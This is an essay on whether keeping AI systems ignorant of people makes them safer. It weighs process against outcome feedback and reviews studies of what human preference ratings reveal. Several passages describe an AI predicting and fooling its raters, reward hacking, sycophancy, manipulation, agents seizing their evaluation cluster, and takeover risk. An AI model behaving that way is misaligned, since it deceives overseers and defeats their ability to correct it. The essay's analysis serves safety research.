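Suppose a company trains an AI to sell insurance and scores it by how many policies it sells. A program can count the sales, so nobody rates anything, but the AI still has to learn what persuades customers. An AI that predicts how metals behave has much less use for that knowledge, even if engineers rate its answers. In the conversation that Bensinger published, Rohin Shah imagines a scale from 0 to 10 for how much a system models people. His main claim is that a system's place on the scale depends mainly on what its developers ask it to do, and less on where the feedback comes from.

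Shah's example was iterated amplification, a training method in which an AI learns from human experts who have AI helpers. He thought that, although people are involved throughout, the method could produce an extremely capable physics system that had learned little about them. He also thinks it is worth steering AI development towards physics and engineering and away from sales and marketing, though he sees this as largely separate from technical work on training methods.

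### Scoring the result or the reasoning

An AI system might be trained to predict how far a steel beam will sag under a load. With outcome feedback, engineers load a real beam and measure the sag, and a program scores the prediction by its error. The system learns almost nothing about the engineers from that score. With process feedback, an engineer reads the calculation and judges each step. She may reject a formula because the physics is wrong. She may also mark down a step for skipping too much algebra or using an unfamiliar method, and the system then learns something about what engineers find easy to follow.

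Developers have good reason to want process feedback, which covers a model's reasoning as well as its final answer. *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (Uesato, Kushman and colleagues, 2022) compared it with feedback on final answers alone, using grade-school problems. Models that learned from final answers alone got the answer wrong about as often as models that learned from people's worked solutions (23.5% and 22.3%). But when the answer was right, the reasoning contained a mistake 19.8% of the time in the first group and 11.4% in the second. For example, one model stated that "there are 2 days in a day" but still correctly counted the face masks someone used over two days.

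Outcome feedback can still come from people. A thumbs-up, for example, scores a whole answer, and the outcome of a conversation is often just the user's reaction. Shah and Garrabrant agreed that outcome scores can be nearly independent of people, but this holds only where someone can measure the result or check it against a known answer.

Garrabrant objected that overseeing a system's reasoning brings information about people into training even when the task itself does not involve people. Shah accepted this and said he had begun the conversation with a stronger claim because he had not appreciated the point about process feedback. By the end, he thought such feedback might be adding an unnecessary risk, but he still would not put resources into developing AI without human models.

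How much an AI system can learn about people from process feedback depends on whether judging reasoning well is a specifically human skill. Garrabrant thought that iterated amplification, done properly, should work almost as well if well-intentioned aliens replaced the humans. Aliens would also reject a wrong beam formula, but they would not share an engineer's taste in notation, so only feedback that reflects such taste would teach the system much about people.

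In simple mathematics, most of what a model learns from feedback seems to come from the task rather than from the people giving the feedback. Uesato and colleagues trained a reward model only on whether final answers were right. Its ratings of individual steps agreed with human judgements 85% of the time, but with the labels it was trained on only 77% of the time. So a model could learn most of what the annotators knew about good steps from correct answers alone. The researchers warn that this may not hold outside mathematics. The reward model also started from a language model, which may already have absorbed people's ideas of a good step.

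The instructions also matter. These annotators had a reference solution and marked only the first major mistake, which left little room for personal taste. Some process feedback needs no annotators. *Efficient PRM Training Data Synthesis via Formal Verification* (2025) uses Z3, an automated logic solver, to label individual steps. *Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) adds that a model trained to judge steps can be gamed like any other reward model, whereas a program checks each step directly.

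### Shah's two guesses

Shah guessed that process feedback might multiply the information about people by ten for a physics system and add about 1% for sales or marketing. Neither figure is based on a measurement, and he said he had made up the ten.

The guesses still help show what his view implies. Suppose outcome feedback gives a physics system one unit of information about people, and process feedback raises the total to ten. If process feedback adds the same nine units to a sales system, and this is a 1% increase, the sales system must already have about 900. Even with process feedback, the physics system would have only about a ninetieth as much information about people as the sales system. On these numbers, the task matters far more than the feedback. But someone designing a restricted system has already chosen physics, and for them the kind of feedback makes a tenfold difference in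 how much information the system has about people.

Counting judgements gives a similar ratio. For *Let's Verify Step by Step* (2023), people labelled 800,000 steps in 75,000 solutions to mathematics problems, or nearly 11 steps per solution. Outcome feedback needs one score per solution. This doesn't confirm Shah's guess, because marking a step as wrong reveals very little about the person who marked it.

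Process feedback, in which people rate each action on its own merits, could teach a system more about people while giving it less reason to influence them. Uesato and colleagues describe an assistant trained to maximise users' overall satisfaction, which could raise its score by steering users towards preferences that are easier to satisfy. With process feedback, a later change in what users want does not raise the score for the action that caused it. Garrabrant agreed that process feedback would add little information in sales, but still felt that it brought a system somewhat closer to manipulation.

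### What AlphaFold shows

Garrabrant asked whether an AI could do superhuman scientific work without learning from people. Shah thought it almost certainly could and cited AlphaFold, DeepMind's system for predicting a protein's three-dimensional shape from its sequence of amino acids. AlphaFold learned from shapes that scientists had determined by experiment, and the accuracy of its predictions doesn't depend on anyone's opinion. It shows that outcome feedback with almost no human opinion in it can produce a system that outperforms people on an important scientific problem.

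AlphaFold answers one kind of question, which people had already defined and for which decades of experiments supplied the answers. It does not choose problems or plan research, so it does not show that an AI could learn to do science in general without learning from people. Shah said he would probably bet against training an AI to reason well across science that way. Such a system would have to discover how to reason by a process like evolution, and copying people is much easier. Garrabrant was not convinced that human decision-making offers so much more than a theory of how an ideal reasoner would decide. Shah disagreed, though not confidently. The general-purpose models that now write mathematical proofs don't settle this, because they typically start from human text.

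Leaving people out also creates a safety risk, because a system that developed its own way of reasoning might become impossible for people to follow. Garrabrant conceded that this could be the larger risk. He wanted researchers to study both approaches because they pose different kinds of danger.

### Ratings by specialists

If Shah is right, a system should learn less about people from specialists' ratings of proofs or bridge designs than from ratings of advice or conversation. A mathematician's vote between a valid proof and one with a gap is mostly evidence about proofs, while a vote between two accurate replies to a worried user is mostly evidence about what people like to hear.

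Researchers' votes fit this pattern fairly well. In *SciArena*, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2025) had 102 published researchers choose between AI answers to questions about scientific literature. Length influenced their choices a little over half as much as it did on Chatbot Arena. The researchers favoured answers whose citations supported the text and marked down answers with irrelevant ones, while users of a general search site rewarded both almost equally. *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data* (Hou, Daumé and colleagues, 2026) reanalysed 12,249 of the votes with more controls and found no significant preference for length, but a slight preference for answers with fewer citations. Neither result shows how layout affects votes, because SciArena removed bold text and bullet points before anyone voted.

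The main reply to Shah's view is that specialists do respond to layout, confidence and familiar style. According to *Mathematical methods and human thought in the age of AI* (2026), a proof has a "smell" from which experienced mathematicians form a first impression before they check the steps. This impression is useful because human authors with poor mathematical intuition tend to make superficial mistakes too. A system trained on mathematicians' ratings could learn to write proofs that make a good first impression even when the reasoning is wrong. *QEDBENCH* (2026) found a similar weakness in two AI judges, which tended to give higher scores to proofs with denser notation, though the correlations were weak (about 0.16 and 0.17) and GPT-5.2 Pro showed no such tendency.

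Developers may also want to add human taste deliberately. *AI has its own style in mathematical proving* (2026) found that AI proofs tend to work through explicit sequences of operations where people would rely on higher-level results, which may make the proofs less intuitive to read. It suggests that fine-tuning on human proofs, or building citation preferences into the training objective, might change this. Either could bring mathematicians' habits into a system that learned without them.

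Pooling ratings makes the reply stronger. Suppose 10,000 people each compare two proofs, and in 8,000 of the pairs one proof is plainly invalid. Style then decides only the other 2,000 votes. If 60% of those go to the more confidently worded proof, the margin of error is about two percentage points, compared with one point if style had decided all 10,000. The system can therefore measure the preference for confident wording almost as accurately from technical ratings as from conversational ones. But it will learn about fewer preferences, because people comparing proofs have little chance to show whether they enjoy flattery or sympathy.

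### How to test the claim

Developers could test this claim by training copies of one model on ratings from technical and conversational tasks, then comparing how well the copies predict human judgements. *WorldPM* (Wang, Lin and colleagues, 2025) reports the closest existing experiment, in which copies of a 7-billion-parameter model were trained on votes from different internet forums, with 800,000 pairs of answers from each. The copy trained only on a mathematics forum correctly predicted 62.9% of Chatbot Arena users' choices. The copies trained on Quora and Reddit, where people discuss almost anything, predicted 60.2% and 55.1%. If technical ratings taught a model much less about people, the mathematics copy should have done worst.

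This counts against a simple version of Shah's view, but the comparison has several weaknesses. The voters were forum users, not vetted specialists, and forums differ in how carefully people vote as well as in what they discuss. The model had also been trained on a great deal of human text beforehand. The mathematics copy may have done well because it had learned to spot mistakes, which Arena users also dislike. *CodeScaler* (2026) reports similar transfer. Its reward model, trained only on code, scored 83.0% on a test involving factual errors planted in chat answers, compared with 80.6% for SkyworkRM, the baseline reward model.

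A larger experiment by Wang and colleagues supports this explanation. They trained models on up to 15 million pairs from StackExchange, the network of question-and-answer sites that includes the mathematics forum. With more votes, the models kept getting better at spotting flawed answers but not at predicting Arena users' choices. They apparently learned more about correctness than about public taste from the extra votes.

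*Where and What to Reward?* (2026) varied the task and the scorer separately. When a program scored the answers, models' gains on open-ended tasks levelled off regardless of the prompts they trained on. With a reward model that had learned from preferences, the gains grew as the prompts became more open-ended. Task and source therefore both mattered, since open-ended prompts did little without the reward model. But the experiment measured the quality of answers, which is only indirect evidence of how well a model understands people.

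A better test would have the same people rate equal numbers of technical answers and conversational replies, so that differences between raters could not explain the result. One copy of a base model would learn from the technical ratings and another from the conversational ones. A third would learn the technical task from a program's scores, and a fourth would get no feedback. All four would then predict how new people would choose between equally accurate answers, where skill at spotting errors would not help. If Shah is right, the conversational ratings would improve these predictions a lot, and the technical ratings would do little more than the program's scores. If both sets of ratings improved the predictions about equally, restricting a system to physics would do little to stop it learning what people in general approve of.

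## The view that safety should not depend on keeping AI ignorant of people

Restricting an AI to technical work may limit what it learns about people, but nobody knows whether the limit would be enough. Paul Christiano thinks developers should not count on it. He considered the idea in *Avoiding the instrumental policy by hiding information about humans* (2021) and concluded that he would much rather have safety methods that work even if an AI understands people well and knows how its developers train it.

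### Saying what raters would say

Suppose engineers train an AI to answer questions about bridges from sensor readings, and they score each answer by whether they agree with it. They want the AI to report what it has worked out from the readings, which Christiano calls the intended policy. But the AI could instead learn to predict what the engineers would say. Christiano calls this the instrumental policy, and he wanted to avoid it.

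Suppose the engineers are right about 970 of 1,000 training questions and wrong about 30, perhaps because some cracks show up in vibration data but aren't visible. An AI that always gives the true answer scores 970, while one that perfectly predicts the engineers' answers scores 1,000. Training therefore favours the second AI, and the engineers have no reason to suspect it because it always agrees with them.

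Removing the 30 bad questions would not solve the problem, because both policies would then score 970 out of 970 and the AI might learn whichever was easier. If it can already predict people, reusing that ability may be easier than learning to put its own knowledge into words that people understand. This makes hiding information about people attractive, since an AI that cannot predict the engineers might have to answer honestly.

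### How the information gets out

Christiano accepts that an AI with no information about people would have no model of humans to reuse. But he thinks some information will always leak in practice, because anything people make reveals something about how they reason and which concepts come naturally to them. A bridge inspection form, for example, shows which faults inspectors look for. The AI could use such hints to improve its predictions and end up with a policy somewhere between honest answering and prediction. Christiano thinks moderate leakage might be fine, but it would make him quite uncomfortable.

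The AI could also learn from the training itself how people see the world. After enough scored answers about cracks, it could infer which cracks the engineers notice, work out what they would believe about a new bridge, and answer based on that instead of what it believes itself. Hiding other information does not prevent this, because the AI needs the engineers' answers for its training. Of Christiano's reasons, this one matters most for pooled feedback, because the ratings would still show what raters believe even if developers removed every page of human writing from the training data. This reason does not apply to a theorem prover that learns only from a proof checker, since no person judges its answers.

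Christiano's last reason is a general distrust of "security through obscurity", the practice of protecting a system by keeping its workings secret. The facts about people that developers would need to hide stay much the same, while AI systems get better at working them out. He has more hope for making the training process too complex for the AI to predict by involving other AI systems in it. Developers could add complexity as the AI improved. He compares this approach to keeping a key secret, and hiding facts about people to keeping the details of a protocol secret.

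Christiano also conceded that hiding information about people does defeat the arguments he had given in two earlier posts for why it is hard to train an AI to answer honestly. The problem may still be hard for other reasons. He said he might return to the idea if other approaches turned out to be dead ends, but that he was "not nearly that desperate yet."

Christiano's post is about whether an AI answers questions honestly. Kumar and Garrabrant wanted honesty from restricted systems, but they also wanted people to be able to check a system's work independently. Leakage and growing capability threaten that goal too, but only if the system learns enough about its reviewers to help it fool them, and Christiano doesn't estimate how much that is.

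### Proving that a system does not know

Developers who rely on an AI's ignorance need a way to confirm it. In the comments on Christiano's post, one commenter suggested looking at designs that forget a given fact however often they are told it. A reply explained that in such designs a second model, the adversary, examines the AI's internal states and tries to extract the fact, and developers train the AI until the adversary fails.

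This works well for a secret that developers can vary. Suppose they toss a coin before each of 1,000 training runs and don't want the AI to retain the result. An adversary that guesses right about 500 times has found nothing. If it guesses right 700 times, the AI's internal states must contain at least about 0.12 bits of information about each toss.

Facts about people in general do not vary from run to run. If most people prefer agreement to correction, the adversary can learn this once and give the right answer every time without looking at the AI, so its success does not show whether the AI has learned it too. To avoid this, developers would need to repeat the whole training process in many worlds where people were different. They could instead limit the adversary's time or computing power so that it cannot learn about people on its own, but then the AI might learn the facts and easily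 disguise them.

This is why Garrabrant's credit scoring example is easier than the problem he wanted to solve. Race varies between applicants, so developers can test whether the system's internal states reveal it. In the conversation Bensinger published, Garrabrant agreed that mutual information requires an underlying distribution, meaning a range of cases with known probabilities. He added that mutual information is intractable to calculate.

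Developers could partly test what an AI has learned about people by varying the raters. They could train some copies of the AI on ratings from people who like short answers and others on ratings from people who like long ones, then see whether an adversary can tell the copies apart. If the adversary couldn't, that would be evidence that the AI had not retained that difference between raters. Developers would still not know whether it had learned the weaknesses that all the raters share, which matter more for safety.

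### What ignorance costs in usefulness

In a 2019 reply to Kumar and Garrabrant, Rohin Shah objected that an AI without human models would not be very useful. As he summarises in his Alignment Newsletter, people want very specific behaviour from an AI, so it needs a lot of information from them about what to do. If it understands all that information, it already has a human model, though perhaps only an implicit one.

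Shah measures this information in bits, where each bit halves the set of behaviours the AI might choose. Suppose an AI can produce 2²⁰ (1,048,576) designs for a city's transit system, and the city wants one of them. Twenty yes-or-no answers are enough to identify it if each answer rules out half of the remaining designs. If the developers withhold the five answers that reveal most about people, such as whether passengers would rather walk further or change trains, 2⁵ (32) designs remain, and the AI has about a 3% chance of picking the right one at random. Withholding ten answers leaves 1,024 designs and a chance of about 0.1%.

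The AI also has to interpret the bits of information correctly. A general preference for actions with little impact provides only a few bits, because it leaves many behaviours open. Shah worried that an AI with a rule strict enough to prevent every catastrophe would probably never do anything, because it would treat those few bits as a complete instruction.

The calculation shows that an AI needs information about its task, but not that all of this information has to be about people. An engineer can ask for a beam that carries ten tonnes, weighs less than 500 kilograms and lasts fifty years. Each requirement rules out many designs but reveals almost nothing about how the engineer thinks. Shah allowed that tools with formal specifications might be an exception, although he expected them to be of limited use. His argument is therefore much stronger for transit systems than for beams or proofs.

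Someone still has to write the specification. *Thoughts on Human Models* says that humans, or systems that do not model humans, would have to turn useful tasks into exact ones that do not depend on people. It also says that explicit specifications usually leave out things people care about. In the transit example, planners could settle the five withheld questions themselves and give the AI only distances and timetables. That would keep much of the psychology out of the system, but the planners would have to know in advance which questions mattered.

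A less useful AI also has to compete with more useful ones. A commenter on the behaviorist genie thought it would be shocking if people gave up so much of an AI's ability for safety. This would probably require a very well-coordinated group or world, and the failure of every other reasonable way to control AI. Shah similarly thought research on avoiding human models would matter mainly if one developer got far ahead of the rest or countries coordinated very closely.

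The same commenter doubted that the restriction would make control much easier, because it is hard to imagine an AI that developers can more or less control until it starts thinking about people. A failure at that point would suggest a deeper fault, which would probably cause trouble in some other way. But Garrabrant's case depends on what inspectors can enforce. If they could reliably notice a physics system thinking about people, the restriction might help them catch a faulty system before it did harm, though it would not repair the fault.

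### The loss of oversight

In Shah's summary of his conversation with Garrabrant, the main argument against avoiding human models is that doing so rules out human oversight of an AI's reasoning, because that oversight teaches the AI about its overseers. Under a strict ban on human models, developers could score an AI's results but not correct the methods that produced them. AI systems might then more often reach correct answers through faulty reasoning, a problem Uesato and colleagues found in models that learned from final answers alone.

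Under the ban, inspectors could still study a finished system, provided they did not feed their judgements back into its training. If they found bad reasoning, they would have to discard the system and build another, and repeated rejection slowly favours systems that get past the inspectors. Developers would lose a direct way to correct reasoning, and information about people would still reach the systems, though more slowly.

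Shah thought that which kind of system was less risky depended on how capable it was. If an AI was only somewhat smarter than people, he thought it was safer to limit it to science and engineering, because it would know too little about people to betray them successfully. He was far more afraid of such a system if it became arbitrarily intelligent. If it had goals, it might seek more resources, and so have reason to learn about the outside world and the people in it. It could do this very quickly and then turn on them. He thought developers who trained a system under human oversight could at least hope they had taught it to try to help.

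### Ignorance as a temporary safeguard

Garrabrant replied that he did not want to use restricted systems forever. He imagined them producing technology that people could use to solve the remaining problems. His example, which he called silly, was a plan to turn Jupiter into a supercomputer and run a simulation of people thinking carefully together. Shah was willing to postpone the harder problem in this way. Using restricted systems only temporarily also partly addresses Christiano's worry about secrecy, because developers would need to keep an AI ignorant only until it had done the work they built it for.

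Partial ignorance could also make the worst results of a bug less likely, as Kumar and Garrabrant argued. It would not rule out extinction. In the Alignment Newsletter's example, a faulty AI with no model of humans pursues an unrelated goal, such as making paperclips, and treats people as obstacles. It is unclear how much protection partial ignorance would give, because a system might be able to hurt people while knowing very little about them.

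There has also been little practical work on avoiding human models. Shah guessed that a plan based on iterated amplification was more than a hundred times as likely to work as one that avoided them. Even if he is right, a small amount of research on a neglected approach could be worthwhile, but his estimate is a good reason not to make it the main plan.

Christiano's objection therefore applies most strongly when ignorance is the only safeguard. If developers have other safeguards too, they lose only one when the AI learns about people. Keeping the AI ignorant interferes least with tasks such as proving theorems, where a program can check the result, and most with tasks where people have to explain what they want or correct the AI's reasoning.

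In November 2026 Christiano warned in a lecture that "there is a high risk of an AI takeover within the next three years." *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm* (Wiblin, 2026) summarises his argument that current training produces models that pursue high scores and increasingly cheat, lie and even manipulate people to get them. In his account, when developers penalise cheating, models sometimes learn to cheat more cleverly, and nobody can yet count on any of the proposed fixes.

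If models manipulate people to get high scores, keeping them ignorant of people could make that harder, and if a program does the scoring, there is no rater to manipulate. The lack of reliable fixes also brings developers closer to the situation in which Christiano said he might reconsider hiding information, although his advice in 2026 was to slow AI development down. But a model can game its grading without knowing much about people. Wiblin describes an incident in which AI agents that OpenAI was testing took over the computer cluster running their evaluation. The agents needed to understand computers to do this, and a system kept ignorant of people might still understand computers very well.

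Christiano also expects training on human feedback (RLHF) to "probably break down at some point", according to BetaKit's *Pioneering safety researcher Paul Christiano unpacks AI's "dangerous moment"* (2026). He predicts that people will soon find large parts of AI development extremely hard to follow. They would then have to rely on AI to review other AI. If so, developers who gave up human oversight of a system's reasoning would lose less than Shah feared, but they would also find it harder to tell whether a physics system had started reasoning about people.

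## What pooled ratings reveal about people

Garrabrant's worry about reviewers and Christiano's worry about leaks both depend on what people's ratings contain. Suppose someone tells a chatbot that the Great Wall of China is visible from the Moon, then chooses between two answers. A vote for the one with headings and bullet points may show only a taste in style. A vote for the one that says the person is right may show approval of agreement or reassurance. Neither vote shows which answer would have changed the person's mind about the Wall. A record of that would be evidence about persuadability, meaning how far people's beliefs or choices can move and what moves them.

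A restricted system could do little harm by learning that people like bullet points. But learning that they like agreement would help it please a reviewer, and learning what changes their minds would help it manipulate one.

### What wins votes in seven datasets

Researchers usually study ratings by choosing a feature, such as length or politeness, and checking whether people reward it. In *What's In My Human Feedback?*, Movva, Milli and colleagues (2026) used a program to find the features instead. They analysed seven public datasets, including votes on Chatbot Arena, upvotes on Reddit and several sets of crowdworkers' choices. They removed mathematics, coding and other questions with an objectively correct answer, so their results apply more to conversation and advice than to technical work.

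Their method first converts each answer into a list of 1,536 numbers representing its meaning. They subtract one answer's list from the other's and pass the difference to a sparse autoencoder, a small neural network that compresses the difference and then rebuilds it. The compressed version has 32 numbers, called features, and the network sets all but about four to zero for a typical pair. With so few available, each feature has to represent a difference that recurs across pairs, such as one answer using emojis. A language model then describes each feature in a phrase, based on some example pairs. The researchers keep a description only if it fits how the feature behaves on 300 other pairs.

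The last step is a logistic regression, which estimates how much each feature changes an answer's chance of winning. It controls for the difference in length between the two answers, because people in many datasets prefer longer answers, and that preference could otherwise make other features look important.

The researchers used a measure called AUC to see how much of people's choices the features explain. Given one pair that answer A won and another that answer B won, AUC is the probability that the predictor gives A a better chance in the pair A won than in the other. Guessing scores 0.5 and perfect prediction scores 1. The features scored 0.672 on average, and a reward model trained on the same data scored 0.766. So a few dozen features, each simple enough to describe in a phrase, achieved about two-thirds of the reward model's improvement over guessing.

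That share was 93% on Chatbot Arena but only 30% on HH-RLHF, Anthropic's dataset of crowdworkers' choices. Movva and colleagues think the gap may partly reflect whether an answer is correct for its particular prompt, which their features can't easily capture. The gap could also reflect subtler knowledge of what people like, and the experiment can't separate the two.

These are some of the features they found, with the change in an answer's chance of winning in percentage points:

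| Dataset | What the answer does | Change |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena | Uses headings, lists and bold text | +19 |
| Chatbot Arena | Refuses the request | −31 |
| Community Alignment | Uses prose instead of lists | −48 |
| Community Alignment | Is optimistic and leaves out criticism | +12 |
| HH-RLHF | Expresses uncertainty or deflects the question | −14 |
| HH-RLHF | Goes along with a violent or illegal request | −14 |
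| PRISM | Declines to give an opinion on a controversial topic | −14 |
| Reddit | Offers anecdotes or encouragement instead of practical guidance | +10 |
| Reddit | Gives a definitive answer | +8 |

Many of the largest effects concern layout or whether the chatbot does what the user asked, but some are more psychological. The crowdworkers behind HH-RLHF gave lower ratings to responses that expressed uncertainty, and Reddit users favored definite answers. A system that learned this could make an unreliable result more appealing to a reviewer by not saying how uncertain it is.

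People in different settings also want different things. To compare the datasets, the researchers had a language model look for the same features in 10,000 pairs of answers from each. Flippant jokes helped an answer on Reddit and Chatbot Arena but hurt it on HH-RLHF. Stressing harms and negative consequences helped on Reddit but hurt on Community Alignment, a dataset with raters from five countries. Only a few preferences held across all the datasets, mainly for direct, relevant answers and structured formatting. A reward model trained on one dataset therefore learns what one group approves of in one setting, some of which may not suit people elsewhere.

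Movva and colleagues warn that their features correlate with people's choices but may not cause them. On Community Alignment, answers that mentioned environmental sustainability were 34 points less likely to win, although three-quarters of the raters described themselves as politically centrist or left-leaning. The examples suggest that raters were probably rejecting irrelevant lectures rather than concern for the environment. When one person asked for stylish outfits for a formal event, the losing answer recommended renting or thrift shopping for the planet's sake. A reward model can still learn to mark down sustainability in general, and so learn something false about people.

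Developers can correct some of these lessons, but only once someone has identified them. On Chatbot Arena, voters often preferred a model that wrote toxic material to one that refused. A reward model trained on the votes scored 8.9% on the safety part of a standard test, where guessing would score 25%. When the researchers reversed the labels on the 1,000 comparisons in which the refusal feature was strongest, the score rose to 46.2%, and performance on the rest of the test held up. The reversed labels no longer match what voters preferred, which might suit the designer of a restricted system.

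### What one comparison can reveal

A comparison between two answers can reveal a preference for some quality only if the answers differ in that quality. If 10,000 people compare answers that all flatter them equally, their votes won't show whether they like flattery.

PRISM and Community Alignment show how much it matters which answers people are shown. Both gave people the same instruction to start a conversation about values. PRISM's answers came from 21 different models, which varied in tone and in whether they engaged with the question at all. Community Alignment used a single model and told it to write four answers expressing diverse values, so the answers varied more in content, for example by recommending luxury or budget options. The same person could have revealed quite different preferences in the two studies.

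This gives designers some control over what a model learns from ratings. If engineers always compared physics answers with the same format and flat tone, their votes would reveal little about their taste in layout or charm. Making two arguments equally convincing would be much harder, because a better argument is usually more convincing. Matching answers also works less well for thumbs-up ratings of single answers, since a reward model can still pick up on the difference between a flattering answer in one conversation and a blunt one in another.

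There is also a limit on how much a vote can reveal. A comparison has two possible results, so the vote carries at most one bit of information beyond the text of the prompt and the answers. Take the earlier example in which 60% of people choose a reply that agrees with them. If the replies appear in random order and you don't know which one agrees, you can only guess how someone will vote, and your uncertainty is one full bit. Once you know which reply agrees, it falls to

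−0.6 × log₂(0.6) − 0.4 × log₂(0.4) ≈ 0.97 bits

Knowing which answer agrees removes only about 0.03 bits of uncertainty about the vote. Over 10,000 votes, that comes to about 290 bits, roughly enough to store 36 letters of plain text.

A general tendency can be learned from relatively few votes. With 400 votes, the standard error is 2.5 percentage points, so a 60% preference is four standard errors away from an even split. Details require far more votes. If 10,000 votes were split evenly among 500 kinds of situation, such as quarrels with a sister or complaints about a landlord, each would get 20 votes and have a standard error of about 11 points, too large to distinguish a 60% preference from chance. A reward model can fill some of the gaps by generalising between similar situations, but much of the information about which situations are similar must come from the text it learned from earlier.

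Models predict votes much less accurately than the limit allows. In *When Data Is the Algorithm*, Djuhera, Ahmed and colleagues (2025) used an independent reward model to check the recorded choices in several public datasets. In four of them, the model agreed with only 70–80% of the choices. A predictor that is right 75% of the time, with its errors spread evenly, removes about 0.19 bits of uncertainty per vote. This is only a rough guide, because AI judges made some of the choices and the reward model makes mistakes.

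### Taste in style

Some of what ratings teach is shallow. *I would rather quit NLP than read another paper like this* (2026) found that people choosing between two responses modestly favour ones that use the phrase "rather than". Four reward models also scored sentences higher with their "rather than" clauses than without them. In one set of sentences, though, only two of the four models showed an effect that clearly went beyond length and tone. A system trained on such scores may pick up a verbal habit that reveals almost nothing about how people think.

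People may not realise what they are rewarding. Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards*, studied the 1,396 people in PRISM who had said in a survey how much they cared about qualities such as factual accuracy, creativity and safety before rating 29,347 answers. Length, formatting and the language of refusals were not in the survey, but they were at least as closely related to the ratings as the researchers' text-based measures of the qualities that were.

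But those measures were crude. When Chen and colleagues instead used other participants' impressions of each model, people did favour models that were strong in the qualities they had called important. So the ratings contain both real judgements of quality and reactions that people would not think to report, and a reward model can learn both without distinguishing between them.

Citations are harder to interpret, because they can reflect good research or only give the appearance of it. Hou and colleagues found that researchers slightly favoured scientific answers with more varied sources, with each standard deviation of extra variety adding 1.8 percentage points to an answer's chance of winning. The same researchers preferred fewer citations overall. In a second, much smaller dataset, researchers marked down answers whose citations didn't match the reference list. They seem to have been judging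 care, but a system could earn the same approval by being careful or by tidying up the references in bad work.

Once a model has learned what people like in general, learning an individual's tastes improves its predictions only a little. Raters in the Community Alignment dataset differed most in whether they preferred lists or paragraphs. They usually chose lists, but Movva and colleagues estimate that 18% of raters preferred paragraphs. Using 16 of each rater's conversations to learn this preference improved the AUC for predicting their other choices by about 1.1%. Chen and colleagues found that personal information improved the prediction of new choices by at most 0.13 percentage points, while a better pooled model improved it by 1.11 points.

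People in PRISM had a median of only six conversations each. With records this short, a system that uses only what it learned from everyone's pooled ratings predicts what someone will like almost as well as one that also uses that person's own history. Longer records might reveal more about each person.

### Approval of agreement and reassurance

*Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2023) provides the best-known evidence that people reward agreement. In the study, GPT-4 compared 15,000 pairs of answers from HH-RLHF on 23 features, such as whether an answer was truthful, assertive or in line with the user's beliefs. A regression on these features alone correctly predicted 71.3% of new choices. A 52-billion-parameter reward model trained on the same data predicted about 72%.

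These crowdworkers liked answers that matched the user's beliefs, but they had many other preferences too, including truthfulness. Matching the user's beliefs was consistently one of the best predictors of which answer they chose, though not always the best, and no single feature changed an answer's chance of being chosen by more than about six percentage points.

Agreement is often the right response, so in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) had a language model judge whether the user's claim was valid as well as how far each answer agreed with it. In HH-RLHF, the preferred answer was the more agreeable one in 35.5% of pairs and the less agreeable one in 24.9%, a gap of 10.6 percentage points. The gap was 8.6 points on Chatbot Arena and 1.5 on Community Alignment.

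Many of these pairs were ties, in which both answers agreed with the user to the same degree. Without the ties, the more agreeable answer won about 59% of the time in HH-RLHF and on Chatbot Arena, close to the 60% in the invented example. On Community Alignment it won about 52% of the time. Almost 70% of the pairs there were ties, so most votes could not show whether raters preferred agreement.

Some of this preference was for agreeing with users who were right. When a user made a valid factual claim, the gap was about 14 points in both HH-RLHF and Chatbot Arena. But on Chatbot Arena it reached 23.4 points when users made invalid claims about morals or their dealings with other people. On Community Alignment, raters slightly preferred the less agreeable answer to such claims. Bhattacharjee and colleagues think the raters' role may explain part of the difference, since Chatbot Arena users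 vote for the reply they like, while Community Alignment may encourage people to think more about values.

The votes also contain some information about when people want agreement. Raters favoured it more strongly when the user had shown little openness to contradiction. On Chatbot Arena, the gap in favour of agreement rose from 7.8 points when the stakes were low to 16.3 when they were high, though in HH-RLHF it fell. A reward model could use patterns like these to predict when flattery will be rated highly, which is more useful for pleasing a reviewer than knowing only that people generally like to be told they are right.

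Given this evidence, the common view that ratings teach models to flatter seems too simple. Ratings may not even be the main source of flattery. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (Yang, Zehr and colleagues, 2026) found that flattery was largely present in three open models before any training on preferences.

Experiments that vary how sycophantic a chatbot is give clearer evidence of what people approve of. In two studies in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025), participants rated sycophantic responses about 9% higher in quality than other responses. In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026), 500 people talked briefly to a sycophantic, a neutral and a challenging chatbot and then chose one to continue with. They chose the sycophantic one 54.6% of the time, compared with the third expected from an even split.

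Those who chose it were especially likely to say that it had understood them best, but no more likely than the others to say that it had given the most useful advice. A developer who recorded only the choices could mistake the pleasure of feeling understood for a judgement about the advice. A reward model trained on those choices would learn to predict them whichever of the two they reflected.

### What changes people's minds

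Ratings directly measure which styles people like and whether they like answers that agree with them, because people see answers that differ in these ways and say which they prefer. Ratings don't directly measure how easily people are persuaded, because they don't record what a person believed before and after reading an answer.

*Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (Naveed and Fain, 2026) measured approval and changes of opinion in the same conversations. Its 200 participants discussed three policy questions, such as whether a four-day working week should become standard, with one of four versions of a chatbot. One version was told to put accuracy ahead of agreement, two were told to be sycophantic to different degrees, and one had no special instructions. On average, people rated the accuracy-first version 3.66 out of 5 for respect and the most sycophantic version 4.47. Yet they changed their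 opinions about equally often, in 36.1% of discussions with the accuracy-first version and 38.9% with the most sycophantic one.

The accuracy-first version moved people further towards disagreeing with the statement under discussion than the ordinary version did. There was weaker evidence that it also made people more likely to lose confidence in their opinions. The ratings alone would have shown a developer which chatbot people liked, but not how it affected their views.

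With about 50 people for each version, the study could have missed a modest difference in how often opinions changed. The instructions may have changed the chatbot's warmth as well as its willingness to disagree. Nobody told the chatbots to change people's minds, so Naveed and Fain did not test how well a system could do that when instructed to. Their results still show that approval is a poor measure of whether opinions changed.

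Ratings can, however, contain evidence about whether raters believe an answer is right. Sharma and colleagues tested this with 266 misconceptions. Crowdworkers compared an answer that explained why a misconception was wrong with one that argued for it convincingly. They could not look anything up, and they were not the users who had stated the misconception. They usually preferred the truthful answer, but less reliably when the misconception was harder to recognise.

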